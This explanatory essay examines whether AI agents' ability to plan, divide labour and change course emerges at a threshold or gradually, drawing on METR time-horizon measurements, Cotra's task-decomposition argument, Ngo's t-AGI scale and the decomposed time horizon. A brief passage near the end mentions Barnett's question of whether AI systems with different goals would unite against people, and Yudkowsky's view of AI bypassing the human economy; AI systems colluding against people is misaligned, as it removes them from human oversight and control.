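# Whether the ability of AI systems to plan, divide labour and revise their approach arrives at a threshold or by degrees

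## What is the ability, and what would make it a threshold?

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act, see the result and act again. Programmers use agents to write and test software. If an agent can finish small jobs alone, an obvious next step is to start many agents at once on a large job. How well this works depends on whether they can plan the work, divide it up and change course when something goes wrong, as human organisations do. Researchers disagree about how AI systems will gain this ability. Some expect a threshold below which a team of agents eventually stops making progress on any big project, and above which it can keep advancing a project of any size. Others expect agents to become able to handle longer and messier projects gradually, with no such threshold.

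Suppose a company gives a thousand running copies of one AI model a software project that would take a skilled engineer a year, and leaves them to work on their own. Each copy has its own working memory, so the others don't know what it has learned until it writes it down. The work might stall within days as copies overwrite each other's code. The copies might steadily produce parts but find new faults every time they try to join them, or they might finish the project.

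A working year is about 2,000 hours, so a perfect division would leave each of the thousand copies about two hours' worth of human work. One agent can handle well over that. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, estimate that the best public models complete tasks of up to 27 hours half the time. If the thousand copies fail, the reason will probably be the planning, the handovers or the repairs, rather than the length of each share.

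A model cannot set up such a team without a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, notes, memory and rules for calling other agents. In a common arrangement, a manager agent splits the project into pieces (called decomposition), gives one to each worker agent and combines the results. The team's success therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold, and a better scaffold could suddenly improve the team without any change in the model.

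### Three skills under one name

Part of the ability is choosing steps and putting them in order. An agent that moves a shop's website to a new database has to copy the customer records before it switches off the old database, and it has to work out this order before it starts.

Dividing work and joining the results is a different skill. For example, one agent might build an online shop's checkout page while another builds its stock list. If the stock list stores prices in cents and the checkout page reads them as dollars, each piece passes its own tests but the finished shop charges a hundred times too much. A good manager agent settles the format before either agent writes code, or at least tests the two pieces together.

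The ability also includes noticing that an approach has failed and changing it. An agent trying to speed up a program may find that its usual optimisation makes no difference. It can try the same optimisation again with small variations, or it can measure where the program spends its time and try a different approach.

These skills need not improve together. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sorts failed runs by two OpenAI models, an older version of GPT-4 and the later o1, by cause. GPT-4 repeated an action that was not working in 12 of 31 failures, and o1 did so in 2 of 32. Poor planning or tool choice accounted for 4 of GPT-4's failures and 6 of o1's, and giving up too early accounted for 8 and 16. The samples are small, and o1's failures came from harder tasks because it had succeeded at more of the easy ones. Still, the drop in repeated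 actions is large, and there was no similar drop in planning failures. None of the categories covered the division of labour.

### How researchers compute a time horizon

The same paper introduced the time horizon, the measure that most of this debate relies on. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

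The measurement starts with people. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. One of the shortest is to pick the shell script out of four file names, which takes three seconds. Working out the rules for converting one data format into another takes 56 minutes, and rewriting a trading simulation to run much faster on a graphics processor takes eight hours. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempted most of the tasks against the clock. The geometric mean of the successful times became the task's length; for 21 tasks without such timings the researchers made an estimate. Each agent then attempted each task about eight times, and an automatic scorer marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Finally the researchers fitted a curve for each agent:

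p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Fitting the curve gives h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

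For o3, an OpenAI model of 2025, h was about 110 minutes. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%. If the factor is five, o3 would complete 22-minute tasks 80% of the time. On the same curve, its chance of success falls gradually as tasks get longer, to 20% at about nine hours and 6% at 46 hours.

METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates with new results, that the time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks and not, as people often assume, how long an agent can run on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance of completing every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours,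 never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The thousand copies will therefore tend to fail on the same pieces, and trying again with the next copy may not help.

A more important limit of the time horizon is that its tasks test planning and changing course far more than dividing work. METR deliberately picks tasks that nobody can trivially split into independent pieces, which is a sensible way to measure difficulty. Under its rules, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. *Against the METR graph*, a critique of the measure in Transformer, quotes the original paper's statement that none of its tasks involve interacting with other autonomous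 agents, and that coordination would probably make them harder.

In a METR note (2026), one of the paper's main authors points out that all the tasks in the suite are self-contained, whereas most work that takes humans months requires collaboration. The author asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon would do a three-year job alone or would need the feedback that a human employee gets from a manager, and concludes that there is no right answer because no task in the suite involves going back and forth with a person.

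The figures are also rough. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5, a model of late 2025, a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%, but changed their doubling time by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis. The choice of subject makes a bigger difference. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, relays the point that machines of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days in chess. A threshold set at a given number of hours of human work would be similarly imprecise.

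### What "threshold" can mean

Writers on the subject use "threshold" for different claims that are easily confused. One is that there is a *threshold in the ability*, meaning that the underlying skill jumps as models improve. On this view, one model cannot divide a project sensibly, a slightly better one can, and there is little in between. Testers could refute this by giving a series of closely spaced models the same scaffold and projects and finding that the plans and handovers get a little better with each model. The models need to be closely spaced because gradual improvement looks like a jump when testers compare only a weak model and a strong one. Pass-or-fail scoring can also hide gradual improvement. Kwa and colleagues converted partial scores into success or failure at a level that represents human performance, which suits measuring a time horizon but would miss slow progress below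 the pass mark.

A *threshold in the effect* is an abrupt change in what a system achieves, caused by a skill that improves smoothly. For example, a river can rise by a centimetre an hour for days but flood the town only when it tops the bank. The best-known argument for an on/off point describes this kind of threshold. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, suggests that agents able to do 80-hour tasks consistently might, as a team, keep advancing projects of any scale, though Cotra doubts that this would fully work. Smooth progress on tests of skill is not evidence against this claim, because the claim assumes that skill improves smoothly. The claim would be weakened if the size of the projects that teams finished grew in step with their skill, without a large jump after a small gain in skill.

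A threshold can also be a *line drawn by convention* on a smooth scale, such as a voting age of 18. The 50% success rate used to define the time horizon is one example. When Kwa and colleagues raised it to 80%, the horizons shrank but the doubling time hardly changed, from 207 days to 204, as one would expect if nothing special happens at either level. Because people choose where to put such a line, observation cannot show that it is in the wrong place. The line would also mark a real threshold, in the ability or in the effect, if systems just above and just below it differed far more than equally close systems elsewhere on the scale.

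The company with the thousand copies could not use its own results to tell which of these claims was true. It would see a series of failed projects and then a finished one whether the skill had jumped or had risen gradually to the level the project required. To find out, someone would have to measure the skill separately from the projects' outcomes.

### Sudden against what?

Whether a change is sudden also depends on what one plots it against. Against calendar time, a curve steepens whenever developers work faster, even if each new model improves on the last by no more than before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. At double speed,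 a skill that would have taken a year to go from poor to good takes six months, and this can happen without an unusually large improvement from any one model to the next.

Plotting ability against training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, removes the effect of when models are released. If a developer waits two years and then trains a model with a hundred times the compute, the result looks like a jump when plotted by date but may fit the existing trend when plotted against compute. But better training methods also improve models, and their effect appears on the compute plot as an unexplained jump.

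A general capability score is a more suitable measure, because it shows whether a particular skill or effect is growing faster than the rest. The usual choice is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concluded from the Anthropic assessment that a moderate rise in this index had recently brought a big rise in the amount of useful research labour that AI supplies. If so, faster general progress over time could not by itself explain such a large effect from a moderate gain. But it is hard to say what counts as "moderate", because the index has no natural unit and its intervals depend on how its makers constructed it.

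Measuring ability in hours of human work can mislead in the same way. METR's note accepts there is a good argument that an AI with fully general human abilities would have an infinite time horizon. If so, growth in the time horizon would have to become superexponential at some stage, with each doubling taking less time than the one before, and a finite gain in skill would appear on the chart as an infinite one.

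A milder case already appears in METR's data. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a human needs. They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of about 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than the next tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and a small gain in skill within the easier range can look like a leap. The available tasks stop at about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect difficulty to rise evenly beyond that. The relation may be unusually flat again, or unusually steep. If it is flat between a week and a year of human work, a modest improvement will take single agents from week-long tasks to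 year-long ones.

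## Why might AI copies pass an on/off point?

One argument for an on/off point is that long human projects are easier to divide than short ones. If every big project is a bundle of smaller jobs, agents that can reliably do the smaller jobs may need little else to finish the big project together. Other arguments for an on/off point concern the abilities of a single agent. An AI as capable as a person might have no limit on the length of its tasks, and tasks beyond a certain length may require little new learning.

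### Big projects as bundles of small ones

Cotra compares how well tasks of different lengths can be divided among people. Fixing one failing test takes a programmer about an hour, and giving each line of the fix to a different person would slow it down, because each step depends on the one before. A simple browser game takes about a day. Two people could share it, but whoever writes the rules soon needs to know how the other is drawing the graphics. A month-long project divides fairly well. One person can build a shop's checkout while another builds its stock panel, with a design document that shows both how the parts fit. Projects that would take one person several years nearly always go to a team.

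Cotra's first premise is that very few tasks take a year in the way that fixing a bug takes an hour. A mathematician's year with one hard conjecture might be an exception, but most big software projects seem to consist of jobs that take a few weeks each. The argument also needs a second premise, that dividing the work and keeping track of it is a job of a few weeks or less. If both are true, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could keep advancing a project of any size. Manager agents would spend their working week dividing up the current goal, worker agents would each do a piece, and with good records no agent would have to understand the whole project.

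The size of the project doesn't matter, because managers can have managers. If each manager agent directs ten others, one manager and ten workers cover 800 hours of work. With four layers of managers, they cover 800,000 hours, or 400 working years, and no agent takes on more than 80 hours. Each new layer repeats what the layer below does, so agents that can run one layer properly can in principle run every layer.

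A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, made a similar argument and guessed that eight-hour pieces would be enough for most tasks. The reader found it hard to picture a messy problem that a person could solve in a week but a manager agent could not break into day-long steps. The reader therefore expected the time horizon on well-specified projects to "go vertical" at some point.

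Cotra's condition is stricter than it may look because agents must complete 80-hour tasks consistently. Horizons at 80% success are about a fifth as long as at 50%, so agents that completed 80-hour tasks 80% of the time would have a 50% horizon of around 400 hours. The best public models have a 50% horizon of 27 hours.

Cotra doubts the second premise, and so doubts that the scheme will fully work. Even on carefully organised projects, people rely on an understanding of the whole project that no list of tickets fully records. Dividing a six-month project into tasks that people without this understanding could carry out might take two months. That is more than 330 working hours, about four times the length of the longest task these agents can handle, so the agent acting as manager would fail even if every worker did well. Another layer of managers would help only if someone could divide the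 planning too, which seems to require the same understanding of the whole project.

Cotra replies that agents are much cheaper and more patient than people, so they could do far more documentation and tracking than any human team would put up with. This might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects. The reply is convincing where the difficulty is the amount of coordination, since agents can write up every decision and test every connection between parts many times a day. It is weaker where the difficulty is choosing the right division to begin with. A company that splits a shop's software into checkout, stock and accounts may find months later that a new tax rule affects all three, and it could not have predicted this from even perfect records of the original plan. Much therefore depends on how fast the effort of dividing a project grows with its size.

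### Solo time and team time

Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Cotra's at METR, conjectures from the same observation that the calendar time a large team needs may be a better guide to a task's difficulty than the time one person needs. In Cunningham's example, counting how often *Anna Karenina* mentions a horse might take one reader ten hours, but 300 people with a page each could do it in about a minute.

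When Cotra wrote in March 2026, METR's tasks ran from one second to about 20 hours, and solo time and team time had been very similar over that range. They may diverge for longer work. If, for illustration, a project of one person-year took a good team two months and a project of ten person-years took it six, an AI that progressed from the smaller project to the larger would have improved threefold in team time but tenfold in solo time. Steady growth in team time would then appear as superexponential growth in solo time, which METR's chart plots. Cotra expected this to start around March 2026 if the conjecture was right. The effect could be weaker on METR's own tasks, because METR picks tasks that are hard to divide.

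Cunningham's conjecture implies faster growth but not necessarily an on/off point. An on/off point would require a ceiling on team time, so that a large enough team could finish a project of any size within, say, two years. But some steps have to wait for others, however many people are available. A software company can't fix the problems its customers will report until they have used the product, and a trial that follows patients for five years can't finish sooner.

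### An AI with no limit on task length

Another argument ignores teams and looks at where progress in AI would have to end. Kwa and colleagues include a version of it in their paper. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Skilled people can do tasks of any length, in the sense that there is no evident number of hours beyond which they can no longer proceed.
2. At some date there will be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means an AI that completes every task expert humans can, with a success rate of at least, say, 50%.
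3. Its 50% time horizon will be infinite.
4. Today's horizons are finite, and exponential growth never reaches infinity, so growth must become superexponential before that date.

An infinite horizon in this sense means that an AI can complete tasks that take people an arbitrarily long time, not that it is all-powerful.

A horizon of 27 hours grows to about 14 working years after ten doublings and about 14,000 working years after twenty, which is still finite. But if the first doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months. If each takes only 1% less, they take 400 months, or about 33 years.

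Very long tasks make the argument more intuitive. Suppose an AI can reliably do work that takes a professional ten years. Work that takes 160 years is four doublings away, so at one doubling every six months the AI would need two more years to reach it. It is hard to say what the AI would be learning in those two years.

Eli Lifland defended a newer forecasting model in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP. Lifland is a forecaster who co-wrote AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. The model also shortens each doubling by a constant factor, but it spaces the doublings by the compute and better methods that go into training, not by months. Lifland now gives about 90% weight to superexponential growth, up from 45% in an earlier version of the model.

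The second step is the obvious weakness because it assumes that AGI arrives. Someone who trusts the exponential trend can reply that if AGI needs an infinite horizon and the trend never produces one, the trend is no reason to expect AGI. Kwa and colleagues avoid this objection by making the claim conditional, "if such systems are ever developed". The conditional claim is hard to dispute, but it gives no date. People who already expected AGI in 2040 can conclude that growth must speed up before then, but they have no reason to expect AGI sooner. Lifland accepts that it is very hard to work out how sharply the curve should bend, and calls this one of the two big limitations of forecasting from time horizons.

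The step from the second to the third also has a problem, because human success falls on long tasks too. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the professionals who had attempted the tasks. On the longer ones, these people often succeeded less than half the time, and their 50% horizon was about an hour and a half, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues think this figure is artificially low, because the payment scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up and move on. But people do fail more often at harder and longer work, and an AI that failed just as often as they do would have a finite horizon.

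Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pointed out a related problem with counting only successful attempts towards a task's length. Suppose one person in 10,000 can do a certain kind of task in an hour and nobody else can do it at all. An AI that completes 30% of such tasks is far better at them than people are, but its 50% horizon would be less than an hour. The distortion could be very large for tasks that take years. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem after about seven years of work, but calling it a seven-year task greatly understates its difficulty, because other mathematicians had been failing to prove it for three centuries.

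Lifland responded by changing the definition. One option is to take a typical worker and assume that this person always finishes eventually, even if only by trying every possible strategy. Another is to ask whether the AI would be very likely to finish each task sooner than the best person in the world. Lifland argues that such an AI would succeed almost every time at tasks of every length. The conclusion then holds, but only for an AI that beats people at nearly everything, which is a stronger requirement than the original argument had.

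### Would the limit disappear suddenly?

Even if the horizon does become infinite, projects need not switch abruptly from failure to success. Lifland expects the curve relating success to task length to flatten gradually, which means that the slope β in the earlier formula falls towards zero. When AXRP recorded the interview, some time before publishing it in August 2026, Lifland thought this did not seem to be happening yet.

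The table below uses the formula to show how the time horizon changes as the slope flattens, for an imaginary AI whose success rate on one-hour tasks stays at 90%. A slope of 0.8, using natural logarithms, is close to that of the models Kwa and colleagues tested.

| Slope β | 50% time horizon | Success on 1,000-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 16 hours | 3% |
| 0.4 | 243 hours | 36% |
| 0.2 | about 30 working years | 69% |
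| 0.1 | about 1.7 million working years | 82% |
| 0 | infinite | 90% |

The horizon goes from 16 hours to infinity, while the success rate on half-year projects rises gradually. A company that gave its agents such projects would see them fail less and less often, and would notice nothing special when the horizon became infinite. The unlimited-horizon argument could therefore be right even if what agents achieve has no on/off point.

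The horizon may also never become infinite. A reader of the blog of the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, objected that even a superintelligent AI is a finite system, so its horizon might grow to 1,000 or 10,000 years but would always be finite. The group agreed that exponential growth is much more common in general, but held that METR's trend should be superexponential on the way to AGI. The reader's objection is supported by the fact that even rare errors would keep the horizon finite. An agent with a 1% chance each year of making an unrecoverable mistake would have a 50% horizon of about 69 years.

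A time horizon of 69 working years would be as good as infinite for most purposes, since few companies plan projects that long. But because it is finite, ordinary exponential growth can reach it. Getting there from 27 hours takes about twelve doublings, and the doublings don't have to speed up.

### Skills that carry over from short tasks to long ones

Lifland has another reason to expect later doublings in task length to be easier, which does not depend on infinity. Going from one-minute to five-minute tasks and going from 100-year to 500-year tasks are both fivefold increases. Lifland told AXRP that the first largely means learning many different skills. The second mostly means getting a little better at skills the AI already has, because anything that can carry out a 100-year task can already plan, correct its errors and switch to a new approach. These skills are useful in almost every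 kind of long task, and at many points within the same task, so a small improvement helps repeatedly.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could produce an on/off point. Suppose an AI needs 100 skills for tasks of up to an hour, 20 more for tasks of up to a week, five more for tasks of up to a year, and none for longer tasks. If it learns two skills a month, it takes more than four years to master hour-long tasks, another ten months to master week-long tasks, and another two and a half months to master year-long tasks. It can then do tasks of any length, although its rate of learning never changed.

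The example treats each skill as something an AI either has or lacks, but an agent may notice 60% of its mistakes, then 70%, then 80%. If longer projects need each skill to be more dependable, there is no last skill to acquire, and the horizon keeps growing gradually.

Lifland recalls that Daniel Kokotajlo, his co-author on AI 2027, held a view of this kind when they began writing the scenario in 2024. He thought models were already very good at most things other than long tasks, and that developers had done little training aimed at them. In his view, the missing skills were mainly noticing and correcting mistakes, breaking down a problem, telling whether the work was progressing and changing approach. He thought a few more tenfold increases in that kind of training might be enough.

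Some evidence comes from software engineering (SWE) tasks whose results are easy to check. An agent can write tests for such a task and keep changing its program until they pass, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) tentatively put the 50% horizon of public models in March 2026 at between a month and several years on tasks of this kind that needed few new ideas. That was around 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. Its explanation is that an agent that keeps noticing and repairing its mistakes has no natural stopping point, and that agents reach this stage sooner where mistakes are easy to spot. The estimate rests on a few demonstrations and a good deal of personal judgement. At 90% reliability, the paper estimated a much shorter horizon.

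The same essay describes where recovery fails. Agents made poor choices, sometimes considered their work good when it wasn't, and made mistakes that were obvious to a person who hardly knew the project. An agent can't repair a mistake it doesn't recognise. Redwood Research also reports that judgement is improving substantially more slowly than the general ability to act on long tasks. The general skills may therefore carry over much further on projects where a test can measure progress than on those where someone has to judge it.

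Long projects may also require learning on the job, which short tasks rarely do. Kwa and colleagues chose one month as a milestone partly because new employees often start to be useful around then. On a few real problems in METR's own code, they found that skilled contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it. A maintainer took five minutes to write simple comments in ten files, a contractor took about an hour and a half, and AI models from 2024 failed in all 30 attempts. The models' overall results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers', which suggests that the models perform like capable people who are new to the code.

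This makes it risky to judge AI systems the way we judge people. Hiring someone for years after a week's trial often works, partly because a person who does well in the first week keeps learning in the following months. AI systems can pass many such trials without being able to do the job. METR's tasks are designed to need little background knowledge, so a model could have a long time horizon on them and still be poor at learning over the course of a long project.

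Kwa and colleagues suggest that an AI with a one-month horizon might be able to acquire background knowledge as a new employee does. Learning would then be another general skill, useful on every later project. It is disputed whether written notes can replace that learning. If they can, one copy in a team of 1,000 could spend a month getting to know a project and the other 999 could start from its notes. Otherwise, each copy would have to learn the project for itself, as would any replacement.

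## Why might the ability grow by degrees?

If every copy of an AI system has to learn a project for itself, bigger projects will stay harder than smaller ones, and teams of agents may become able to handle them only gradually. Researchers who expect this have proposed scales with many levels instead of a single threshold. They also argue that an apparent leap from small projects to huge ones can be a small step on a better scale.

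### A scale of human working time

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, proposed one such scale in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). Ngo thought that treating AGI as a single threshold made less sense the closer AI came to it. Ngo calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t and the AI has no time limit. The table gives some of Ngo's examples.

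| Time the experts have | What the AI must do better than they do |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Recognise objects, judge whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | Answer questions about a short text, look up facts |
| 1 hour | Sit exams, write short articles, diagnose patients |
| 1 day | Develop a new app, review a scientific paper |
| 1 month | Found a startup, supervise a large project, write an operating system |
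| 1 year | Basically everything |

Supervising a large project appears only at the one-month level, but people also plan during much shorter tasks. A student divides an hour among exam questions, and a programmer who has a day to build an app drops a design that isn't working. Planning, dividing work and changing course don't begin at any particular level on this scale.

To cover teams, Ngo adds a number of people, n, so that a (t, n)-AGI beats any group of n people working together for time t. The company with the thousand copies could ask whether the copies beat five people working for a month, fifty people for a month or fifty people for a year, and each would be a separate achievement. Ngo usually thinks of superintelligence as an AI that beats all eight billion people working together for a year. As one reader objected, eight billion people could not really collaborate on a task, so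 nobody could test an AI against the far end of the scale.

Ngo stops at one year because longer projects, such as proving Fermat's Last Theorem, almost always break down into parts that people can do without understanding the whole. Cotra makes much the same argument with 80 hours in place of a year. Both accounts therefore have a point beyond which the size of a project hardly matters, but Ngo's comes at projects about 25 times as long. AI systems would be doing a great deal of useful work before they reached it.

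### Why long tasks might stay hard

Ngo expected AI to move up this scale slowly because it is hard to stay coherent over a long time. People struggle with it too, although evolution presumably selected for it. The longer a language model works, the less its situation resembles its training data. Training on long tasks is also slow and expensive. With 100 machines running continuously for a year, a developer could collect 876,000 attempts at a task that takes the AI an hour, but only 1,200 at one that takes it a month.

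The argument from evolution is the weakest of these. A reader replied that people have had the tools of abstract thought for only about 50,000 years, which gave evolution little time to make them good at long, complex plans. The cost of training is a better reason, provided agents can learn long tasks only by practising them.

Daniel Kokotajlo disputed this in a reply to Ngo. He thought developers could use far less computation by training AI mostly on shorter tasks and then fine-tuning it a little on longer ones. He guessed that training AGI with the methods of 2020 would take about 10²⁹ arithmetic operations. He believed that Cotra and others had something like 10³⁶ in mind, ten million times as many, because they expected AGI to need a lot of practice on long tasks.

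Ngo's rough guess was that t would grow tenfold every year and a half, which put coherence over several days six or seven years away. Kokotajlo expected growth to start slowly and then accelerate. He put t at 100 seconds in 2025 and 2,000 seconds in 2026, compared with 25 and 100 seconds in his version of Ngo's forecast. He expected t to become infinite in 2027, whereas in his version of Ngo's forecast it would not reach 250,000 seconds, about nine working days, until 2031.

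Kokotajlo gave two reasons for the acceleration. An AI that is very good at all half-hour tasks should need only a little more training to do much longer ones, and it could also do part of the work of AI research, so the next improvement would come sooner. This feedback makes growth sudden only when measured in calendar time, so Kokotajlo also forecasts growth by degrees, at least until the steps come very fast. He warned that his view and Ngo's would not diverge strongly until it was "pretty much too late".

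Both guesses for 2026 look low compared with METR's result of 27 hours, or about 97,000 seconds, for the best public models. But a t-AGI has to beat most experts at most cognitive tasks, which is much harder than succeeding half the time on METR's tasks.

Another of Ngo's readers, Steven Byrnes, doubted that a task's length was the right thing to measure. Byrnes once spent a month or two working out how to think about a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. By the end, Byrnes could say at once how a weaker laser would affect the rest of the design, even though the question was new. Summarising a 10,000-page book might also take a person a month, but Byrnes expected AI to manage that soon and thought the lidar work would need new kinds of algorithm.

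Ngo agreed that month-long tasks would not all become possible at once, but expected the gaps between them to be shorter than one would otherwise think. An expert with a month to summarise a book would also develop many connected new ideas about it, so AI might be able to write a passable summary long before it could match a really good one. If Byrnes is right, however, an AI could steadily master the tasks that need no new concepts and then stop improving, so steady growth on Ngo's scale would not prove that its ability to form new concepts was growing too.

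### How often could you replace the workers?

In a 2026 discussion under Redwood Research's essay on huge, easily checked software projects, a reader objected that the essay's long time horizons partly reflected how easily such projects can be handed from person to person. The reader proposed a different measure, based on how long each person would need to stay. Suppose a company can hire as many people as it likes, but each works on the project for T hours and then leaves for good. The measure is the value of T at which these workers would match the AI.

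Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the essay, broadly agreed, named the measure and defined it more exactly. An AI has a *decomposed time horizon* of one week if it has a 50% chance of matching a team in which each person works for a week before being replaced. The team's total labour may not exceed about 100 times what the project would normally need. Without this cap, a company could make up for extremely short shifts by hiring a vast number of people.

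A relay works in series, as one person would, but nobody in it remembers the project from the beginning.

A simple model shows how a relay with short shifts could finish a long project. Let W be the hours one person would need for the whole project, s the length of a shift and c the time a newcomer spends catching up. Each shift then leaves s − c hours for new work, so the relay needs this many hours in total:

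H = W · s / (s − c)

For a six-month project, W is about 1,000 hours. Suppose a newcomer needs an eight-hour day to read the notes and the code. With week-long shifts, the relay takes 1,250 hours. With two-day shifts, it takes 125 people and 2,000 hours, still far below the cap of 100,000 hours. With one-day shifts, the project makes no progress, because each person spends the whole shift catching up. The cap rules out only relays in which people spend more than 99% of their time catching up.

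An AI that matched the two-day relay could therefore finish a six-month project with a decomposed time horizon of two days, while an AI that matched only the one-day relay would fail. On the ordinary scale, the better AI seems to have leapt to six-month projects, but its decomposed time horizon is only twice the other's. The company would still see a sudden change in what its agents could finish, even though the measured gain in skill is smaller.

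Whether the next leap is to projects of any size depends on whether newcomers need longer to catch up on larger projects. If a newcomer always needs one day, two-day shifts are enough for a project of 1,000 hours or 1,000,000. If a newcomer needs a week to understand a ten-person-year project and a month to understand a larger one, each increase in shift length brings somewhat larger projects within reach. Written records shorten the catching up, but evidence from real relays suggests that it can easily take a whole shift. When programmers tried ten-minute shifts in 2018, they solved some problems, though less efficiently than one person working alone, and some spent their whole turn reading what others had written.

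The reader's main example was rewriting an existing program when a full set of tests is available. A newcomer can choose a failing test, look up what the old program does, write the missing part and run the other tests to check that nothing else broke. People could reliably move the project forward with only a few days each. The reader expected such a team to write poor code and make many mistakes wherever the tests didn't cover, and saw roughly that pattern in AI agents' work. Greenblatt thought it reasonably likely that the decomposed time horizon on these projects was only a few days.

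A low decomposed time horizon can still have a large effect. Greenblatt argued that an AI with one of about a week could speed up AI research a lot, whereas an ordinary one-week horizon would matter much less. The comparison with people may also be unreliable, because agents are already extremely good at taking in a complicated project from written notes. An AI could therefore do better in a relay than people who are individually just as good at a week's work. Greenblatt suggested that it might be simpler to keep the ordinary time horizon and measure it separately for different kinds of task.

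Another reason success might spread gradually across projects of the same size came up in the same discussion. If every hour of work carried the same independent risk of a fatal mistake, an AI's 50% time horizon would be about 6.6 times its 90% horizon, since ln 0.5 / ln 0.9 ≈ 6.6. Redwood Research expected a far wider gap on easily checked software by the end of 2026, with horizons of years to decades at 50% and hours or days at 90%. To explain this gap, another reader proposed that some projects contain a trap, a part that needs taste or a new idea, and that bigger projects are only slightly more likely to contain one. Greenblatt agreed that some of the projects had parts that tend to be hard for AI. If so, better agents would get past more traps and finish a growing share of projects of every size.

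### Coordination and the people who fill the gaps

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett makes the more general claim that the ability to coordinate is continuous and will probably increase in small steps. If so, people would see groups of AI systems act together on a modest scale before a large one. Barnett expects some AI systems eventually to coordinate far better than people do, but not simply because they have become more intelligent.

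Barnett was writing mainly about whether AI systems with different goals would unite against people. For copies working for one company, the main problem is a lack of shared knowledge rather than conflicting interests. Barnett's claim is also more a plausible expectation than a measured result, and continuous growth could still be fast or slow. But the claim does make it less likely that coordination will appear all at once in a model whose predecessor had none.

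Ngo has also argued that people will smooth out the effects of AI. In late 2021, Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed whether the history of AI would contain sharp thresholds. Yudkowsky thought that complicated systems often contain them, and that people imagine a smooth curve only because they don't know the details. Ngo replied that AI's effects should not have too many thresholds, because people will always do whatever AI can't.

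Suppose a project consists of 100 tasks that each take a person one day and must be done in sequence. If AI can do five of them almost instantly, the project takes 95 days, and each further task it can do saves another day. The project doesn't suddenly speed up when AI learns to plan, because a person was already doing the planning.

This is a good argument about mixed teams, but it doesn't apply to AI working alone. If AI has mastered 99 of the 100 tasks, the mixed team finishes in about a day, but AI alone never finishes. Yudkowsky accepted something like Ngo's argument for the period before AGI, but concluded that companies will profit from adding one AI skill to mostly human work, with little effect on GDP, until AI can bypass the human economy entirely.

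A very small human contribution can hide the difference. Redwood Research reports that a person spent an hour or two writing guidance before agents did 3 to 12 months' worth of useful work on each of two large software projects. The person also had to remind the agents of priorities and nudge them to continue. Greenblatt expected large gains from having someone give the agents 15 minutes of advice a day. A company's output could therefore rise smoothly for years while the company learned very little about what its agents would do without that advice.

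### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra combines a starting point with growth by degrees in *Six Milestones for AI Automation* (2026), an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The first milestone in any sector is *adequacy*, when machines can keep producing something without people, however slowly. Farming has not reached it. Tractors and combine harvesters have raised harvests enormously, but if nobody could do any farm work, they would stand idle and people would starve. Machines can therefore add a lot to output without being able to produce anything alone.

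The next stage is *parity*, when removing the AI would slow a sector down more than removing the people would. People may still be better at many important tasks at this stage. *Supremacy* is when removing the people would increase output. Chess has reached supremacy, since the best a person can do when paired with a strong chess program is accept all its moves.

Adequacy is a threshold in the sense that AI systems go from producing nothing without people to producing something. But Cotra suggests that just past that point, tens of thousands of agents doing AI research might write a huge amount of terrible code and advance the field only a little over years. Most of the improvement would still lie ahead, and Cotra expects it to continue through parity to supremacy. This is a much weaker claim than saying that agents can handle a project of any size well once they pass a threshold.

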